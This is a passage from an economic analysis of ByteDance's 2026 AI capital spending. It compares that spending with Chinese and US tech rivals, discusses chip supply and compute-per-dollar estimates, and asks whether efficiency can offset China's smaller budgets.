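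ByteDance's AI revenue was running at about $4 billion a year in July. That is 14% of the 200 billion yuan plan, noticeably higher than Rhodium's average, but only 6% of $70 billion. The same revenue would cover about three quarters of a year's depreciation on the 200 billion yuan plan, or a third of that on $70 billion, but would leave nothing for electricity, staff or servers bought in other years. Rhodium's main point therefore holds for ByteDance, whose AI services do not yet pay for the equipment they use.

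Unlike the laboratories, ByteDance has another source of money. If it earned $40 billion in 2026 after deducting an assumed $8 billion of depreciation on existing equipment, it would have about $48 billion before capital spending, because depreciation takes no cash. The 200 billion yuan plan would leave $19 billion of that, while spending $70 billion would leave ByteDance $22 billion short. The September loan could cover that shortfall once, but a second year at the same level would probably require another loan, a sale of shares or much higher profit.

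AI may also help pay for itself by making the older business more profitable. Better models can choose videos that keep people watching and match advertisements to viewers more accurately, and ByteDance's $4 billion doesn't include any of that income. The company's revenue was running at about $240 billion a year in the first half of 2026. An increase of about 5% with no other costs would cover the yearly charge on $70 billion of spending, and less than 2% would cover the charge on the original budget. Gains of that size are plausible for a business that depends so heavily on recommendations, but ByteDance hasn't published any measurement of them. Some of the spending may only protect existing revenue by keeping users from leaving for a rival's AI products.

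Rhodium warns that weak household spending in China reduces the advertising and e-commerce profits that pay for AI. Douyin's e-commerce business slowed in late 2025, which fits this warning. TikTok gives ByteDance some protection. Revenue outside China grew nearly 50% in 2025, compared with about 20% in China, and exceeded 30% of the total in the first half of 2026. 凤凰网 reports that TikTok Shop sold nearly $100 billion of goods in 2025, although most of that money goes to the sellers.

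Chip supply limited ByteDance more than money did in 2026. Banks offered it 50% more than it first asked for, at a lower margin than before, even though Chinese technology shares were already falling. Over the same months, it received only a small fraction of the H200s it wanted, and Huawei could not meet demand. Wright's view would fit ByteDance better if spending stayed at the levels its managers discussed in May. The $100 billion mentioned for 2027 would exceed the $48 billion estimated above by $52 billion, nearly twice the size of the September loan.

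## Comparison with Chinese and US technology companies

ByteDance's plan to spend more than 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) in 2026 is large for a Chinese company but small by US standards. Meta, its closest American counterpart, spent $34.9 billion between July and September alone, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly count of spending by four large US companies. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the same three months, more than the $70 billion ByteDance was discussing for the whole year.

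### Spending by company

The table shows actual spending for one quarter of each year, where companies publish it, and the latest plan or guidance for all of 2026. The ByteDance row is based on anonymous sources cited by Zhang and Xing, Feng, and Bloomberg. Alibaba's amounts come from 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) and Tencent's from 东方财富网's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026), which both relay company results. Baidu's figure, for the June quarter, comes from Caixin Global.

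| Company | July–September 2025, actual | July–September 2026, actual | Whole of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | not published (150–175 billion yuan for the year) | not published | plan: more than 200 billion yuan; discussed: up to $70 billion |
| Alibaba | 31.5 billion yuan | 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) | – |
| Tencent | 13.0 billion yuan | 81.4 billion yuan ($12.1 billion) | guidance: a peak year, no amount |
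| Baidu | about 4 billion yuan (April–June) | 11.4 billion yuan ($1.7 billion) (April–June) | – |
| Amazon | $36.1 billion | $78.7 billion | guidance: about $220 billion |
| Microsoft | about $35 billion | about $45 billion | guidance: $170 billion |
| Alphabet | $24.0 billion | $51.4 billion | guidance: $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $19.4 billion | $34.9 billion | guidance: $135–145 billion |
| Oracle | – | – | estimate: $40–65 billion, including a sixth company |

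The 2025 amounts for Tencent, Baidu and the US companies are calculated from growth rates. 东方财富网's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026) gives Tencent's growth rate in its title. Microsoft's quarterly figures are Fitzgerald's totals minus the figures for the other three companies.

The Oracle estimate also comes from subtraction. Moody's expects six US companies to spend more than $785 billion in 2026, and four of them issued guidance in July that totaled $720–745 billion. That leaves roughly $40–65 billion for Oracle and one other company.

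By the end of October the guidance for those four was $720–740 billion, a range that EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) also reports. Microsoft had lowered its figure by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity to it. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

### Alibaba's three-year plan and Tencent's sudden rise

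In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would invest 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, an average of 127 billion a year. ByteDance's original plan for 2026 was about a quarter larger than that average.

Alibaba has been spending faster than its plan required. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review by the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, reports that Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the financial year that ended in March 2026. It spent another 118 billion in the next two quarters. If the three-year plan began in April 2025 and all of this spending counts toward it, Alibaba had spent 64% of the planned 380 billion yuan in half the time, and at that rate would reach the full amount around the middle of 2027.

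饶 (2026) reports in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* that Alibaba's Eddie Wu expected investment to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028. The possible cut he mentioned in November was to a long-term target that had presumably grown well beyond the original plan, so it doesn't mean that spending is about to fall. Alibaba's free cash flow was minus 34.5 billion yuan in the September quarter, and Wu expects it to turn positive in the second half of 2028, as its T-Head unit supplies more chips.

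Tencent spent little in 2025 because it could not get enough AI chips, according to Rhodium Group. It then spent 134 billion yuan in the six months to September 2026. If it spends as much in the December quarter as it did in the September quarter, its spending from April to December alone will exceed 215 billion yuan.

In September, Everlyn and colleagues described ByteDance as the largest spender in China. That was reasonable for 2025, but Tencent may have overtaken ByteDance in 2026 unless ByteDance spent well above its 200 billion yuan plan.

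Demand for AI agents explains some of Tencent's increase. Tencent reported in its third-quarter results that WorkBuddy, its office agent, used over 100 trillion tokens a day. That is more than half of what ByteDance reported for all uses of its Doubao models in June.

However, part of the jump is due to timing. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* quotes Tencent's strategy chief, James Mitchell, as calling payments in the second and third quarters abnormally high. Mitchell expects them to stay near that peak through 2027 and then probably fall.

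### The Moody's and Rhodium totals

Moody's published its forecast on 27 August 2026 in *Core resilience and strong growth prospects temper AI capex pressures on hyperscalers*. Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*, Moody's expects capital expenditure by leading Chinese technology companies to rise from $65 billion in 2025 to about $140 billion in 2026 and $165 billion in 2027. The six US companies would spend 5.6 times as much as the Chinese group in 2026, and close to $1 trillion in 2027.

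Moody's cites the $70 billion figure for ByteDance, and its total very likely includes that amount. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent about 197 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. If they had continued at the pace of the June quarter, they would have spent about 460 billion yuan ($69 billion) in the year. Adding $70 billion for ByteDance gives $139 billion, which is close to Moody's total. Spending by smaller companies could also explain the difference between the three companies' spending and that total.

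Rhodium's total of 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) is almost the same but covers a different group of 13 companies: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, three state telecom carriers, two AI laboratories and four data-centre landlords. Rhodium compares this total with about $800 billion of US data-centre investment. The Chinese figure is 17% of the US one, within Rhodium's published range of 15% to 20%.

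Rhodium's total probably includes ByteDance, even though the company isn't on the list. Rhodium calls ByteDance's plan the largest contributor to this year's growth. A rise from 150 to 200 billion yuan would hardly make it that, because Alibaba and Tencent each increased their spending by around 30 billion in the June quarter alone, so Rhodium probably used a figure closer to $70 billion. But a full $70 billion would leave only about 460 billion yuan for all the other companies, and Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had already spent 208 billion in the first half by Rhodium's count. Rhodium doesn't state the amount, but it was probably between 200 billion yuan and $70 billion.

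An older estimate also suggests that the total includes ByteDance. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* cites Renmin University research that forecast 490 billion yuan of AI investment in 2025 by a group explicitly including ByteDance and the telecom carriers. Rhodium's growth rate implies a similar 459 billion yuan for that year.

The next table shows how the comparison changes with ByteDance's treatment, using $30 billion for its reported plan.

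| Treatment of ByteDance | Moody's total | Share of US level | Rhodium total | Share of US level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published total, unchanged | $140 billion | 18% | $139 billion | 17% |
| Included at $70 billion, but it spends $30 billion | $100 billion | 13% | $99 billion | 12% |
| Left out, and it spends $30 billion | $170 billion | 22% | $169 billion | 21% |
| Left out, and it spends $70 billion | $210 billion | 27% | $209 billion | 26% |

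For Moody's, the second row is the most plausible, because the 200 billion yuan plan has better support than the $70 billion figure. In that row, the US companies would outspend the Chinese ones by almost eight to one.

Other forecasts are similar. Capital Group, an investment firm cited in Lee's *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, expects major US technology companies to increase their spending from $425 billion in 2025 to $791 billion in 2026, and Chinese ones from $57 billion to $118 billion. The ratio of US to Chinese spending would fall from 7.5 to 6.7, but the difference would grow from $368 billion to $673 billion.

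The gap could widen further in 2027 if the US spending forecast in S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) is right. Chinese state investment could narrow it. Lee reports that the authorities were considering a still unfinished proposal to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of AI data centres. That would average 400 billion yuan a year, twice ByteDance's 2026 plan.

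### Problems of comparison

Microsoft's financial year ends in June, Oracle's in May and Alibaba's in March. Alibaba's spending of 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026 therefore leaves out the two quarters in which it spent the most. Microsoft usually forecasts by financial year, so its $170 billion may not cover the same twelve months as Amazon's $220 billion.

Companies also count different things as capex. Amazon includes warehouses as well as data centres, and its cloud business accounted for only about 65% of its capex in the September quarter. Tencent includes land, offices and intellectual property. Sources can also differ on the same company's capex in the same quarter. Rhodium puts Tencent's for April to June at 59 billion yuan, while Caixin Global puts it at 52.8 billion, perhaps because one figure is cash paid and the other is the value of assets acquired.

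The sources differ more on Microsoft's June-quarter capex. Caixin Global puts it at $31.9 billion, whereas Fitzgerald's totals and growth rates imply about $41 billion. The gap probably arises because Fitzgerald includes finance leases (long rental contracts that accountants treat much like purchases) and Caixin Global doesn't.

US companies have also committed to large future rent payments that neither figure includes. *Moody's flags $662 billion risk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in February that five companies had signed $662 billion of leases that had not yet begun. By August, six companies had over $820 billion of such commitments, according to Caixin Global. Moody's Ratings (2026) explains that many of these leases are for buildings still under construction, and that uncertainty about renewals lets companies record very short lease terms. The true commitments may therefore be larger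 than reported.

ByteDance rents nearly all its data-centre space in China, so it can spend most of its capex on equipment. Alphabet builds more of its own, and about 35% of its technical spending in the September quarter went on data centres. Applying the remaining 65% to its full-year guidance gives about $130 billion for servers and networks. That is 4.3 times ByteDance's whole plan, while Alphabet's total capex is 6.7 times the plan.

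Chinese companies also rent computing capacity abroad. Everlyn and colleagues expected the companies' overseas leases to double to nearly 4 gigawatts between 2026 and 2029, not counting hundreds of thousands of GPUs rented from Western clouds. The forecast came two months before Washington restricted such rentals.

Price rises make capex growth a poor measure of growth in computing capacity. Alibaba attributed its 60% capex increase in the September quarter partly to more expensive chips and components. BOFIT reports that the value of China's imports of integrated circuits and related parts rose 58% in the first seven months of 2026, while the volume of integrated circuits imported rose only about 8%. Some of the difference must come from a shift towards better chips, but much of it evidently comes from higher prices.

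Lower costs in China have the opposite effect. Moody's finds that buildings and cooling cost much less per megawatt than in the US, and regional governments add subsidies, tax relief and cheap land. The effect on the total is modest, because buildings make up only about an eighth of the cost of a Chinese AI site by the earlier estimate, and electricity makes up 7% of its yearly cost.

China looks much closer to the US in data-centre capacity than in spending. The International Energy Agency counted 52 gigawatts in the US and 28 in China at the end of 2025, and expects 100 and 67 by 2030. China would add 39 gigawatts and the US 48, even though Chinese companies spend about a sixth as much. This is probably because many Chinese sites hold ordinary servers or weaker accelerators, or are partly empty.

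### Computing power per dollar

Suppose one company in the US spends $1 billion on equipment with Nvidia's B200 chips, while another in China buys either H200s or Huawei's Ascend 950DTs. ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster gives a B200 price of about $69,000 per chip, including server and network. Equipment costs for the H200 and 950DT are based on the chip prices given earlier and the assumption, also used in the estimate for a Chinese site, that accelerators make up 60% of the total.

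The example also assumes that the Nvidia chips reach 40% of their maximum speed in training and the Ascends 30%. Buildings cost $10 million per megawatt in the US and $4.5 million in China. A B200 needs about 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, and the other two chips need about 1.3 each. The speeds are in quintillions (millions of trillions) of 8-bit operations per second.

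| | B200 in the US | H200 in China | Ascend 950DT in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for $1 billion of equipment | 14,400 | 30,000 | 37,500 |
| Maximum speed | 65 | 59 | 38 |
| Speed in training | 26 | 24 | 11 |
| Extra cost of buildings | $260 million | $170 million | $215 million |
| Training speed per $1 billion, buildings included | 21 | 20 | 9 |

Because construction is cheaper in China, a dollar spent on H200s there buys almost as much training as a dollar spent on B200s in the US. But ByteDance received only about 10,000 H200s on the mainland. A dollar spent on Huawei's Ascend chips buys less than half as much training as one spent on B200s, and would still buy about 40% less if the Ascends also reached 40% utilization.

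On these assumptions, a spending gap of 5.6 to 1 would become a gap in training power of about 12 to 1 if Chinese companies bought only Ascends. The actual gap depends on how many Nvidia chips they can still get and on which chips the American companies buy. Alphabet, for example, designs its own accelerators and doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on them. The 950DT compares better at generating answers than it does in the table, because its memory is nearly as fast as the H200's.

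### Where the Seed models stand

ByteDance is strongest in video. Everlyn and colleagues call its Seedance model the state of the art in video generation, ahead of models from US companies with far larger budgets. Among language models, however, they single out GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, from two smaller Chinese companies, and mention ByteDance's Doubao for its number of users.

The evidence on Seed's language models is mostly indirect. In its quarterly results, Tencent reported that its Hy4 model ranked first among Chinese models on the Agent Arena leaderboard on 6 November. The leaderboard's measures include task completion and user satisfaction. Any Seed model on the list that day must have ranked lower. Tencent had an incentive to choose a ranking that favoured it, so this doesn't establish that Hy4 is better overall.

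Chinese models as a group were about seven months behind US models in the summer, according to an Epoch AI estimate that BOFIT cites. If that estimate compares the best model from each country, Seed is further behind whenever another Chinese laboratory leads. Seed's managers have also admitted that the team is well behind OpenAI and Anthropic. None of these assessments includes a score for Doubao 2.1 Pro, so it is unclear exactly how far it trails the best American models.

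### Efficiency against quantity

Chinese laboratories have come close to American ones with much less money. Lee cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the leading US and Chinese models at 2.7% in March 2026. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the US, about 23 times the $12.4 billion in China. The investment figures exaggerate ByteDance's disadvantage because they mainly count money from outside investors, and ByteDance pays for most of its AI work from profits.

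According to BOFIT, Chinese developers reduced their need for chips by focusing on more efficient calculation and accepting slightly lower accuracy in return for speed and a lower cost per task. Many also publish their models' parameters, which lets other companies build on their work. Four of the five best models with published parameters were Chinese.

If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to a third every year, a laboratory seven months behind the leader would need about half as much computing as the leader had used. It would have to be about 20 months behind to need only a sixth. If Chinese laboratories really have a sixth of the computing and trail by only seven months, the wait for better methods explains only part of how they keep up.

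Greater efficiency is one possible explanation. Another is that US companies use much of their hardware to serve customers, so the difference in computing for research may be smaller than the difference in capital spending. Chinese laboratories have also had outside help. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report for Rhodium Group, list chip smuggling, renting computing power abroad and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. They warned in August that tighter US rules could cut off this help, and in November the US government restricted the rentals. The seven-month estimate predates that restriction.

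Goujon and colleagues rate China and the US-led group of countries as equal in AI models but put the US-led group far ahead in cloud infrastructure. They also note that leading Chinese developers have repeatedly named the shortage of computing as a core constraint. These complaints are believable, although developers can use them to excuse a weak model or ask for state support. Stan reports that even DeepSeek, which is known for its efficiency, has admitted limits on the models it can train.

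An efficiency advantage is also hard to keep. When DeepSeek publishes a method that halves the cost of training, an American laboratory can use it too, and still has several times as many chips. A small difference in test scores may understate the lead, because the last few points on a test are often the hardest to gain.

Lee expects computing power to matter more as the industry moves to agents and robotics, which need a lot of it after training as well as during it. If US companies keep outspending Chinese ones by hundreds of billions of dollars a year, they can run more experiments and may pull further ahead. But if revenue disappoints, the US companies will have idle data centres and heavy depreciation, while the Chinese companies will have lost less.

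The evidence so far supports a limited version of the efficiency argument, that Chinese laboratories can stay within months of the leaders on a much smaller budget, at least while they can learn from the leaders' models and rent some of the same chips. It gives little reason to expect them to overtake the US in every area.

ByteDance's own results fit this. A full training run for Seedance 2.0 cost an estimated several hundred million yuan, which the company could easily afford, and it has long experience with video from Douyin. A language model on the scale that Seed's managers attribute to the US leaders would need tens of thousands of H200s for months, several times as many as ByteDance has received in mainland China. More efficient methods could reduce that number, but ByteDance would first need enough chips to test them.
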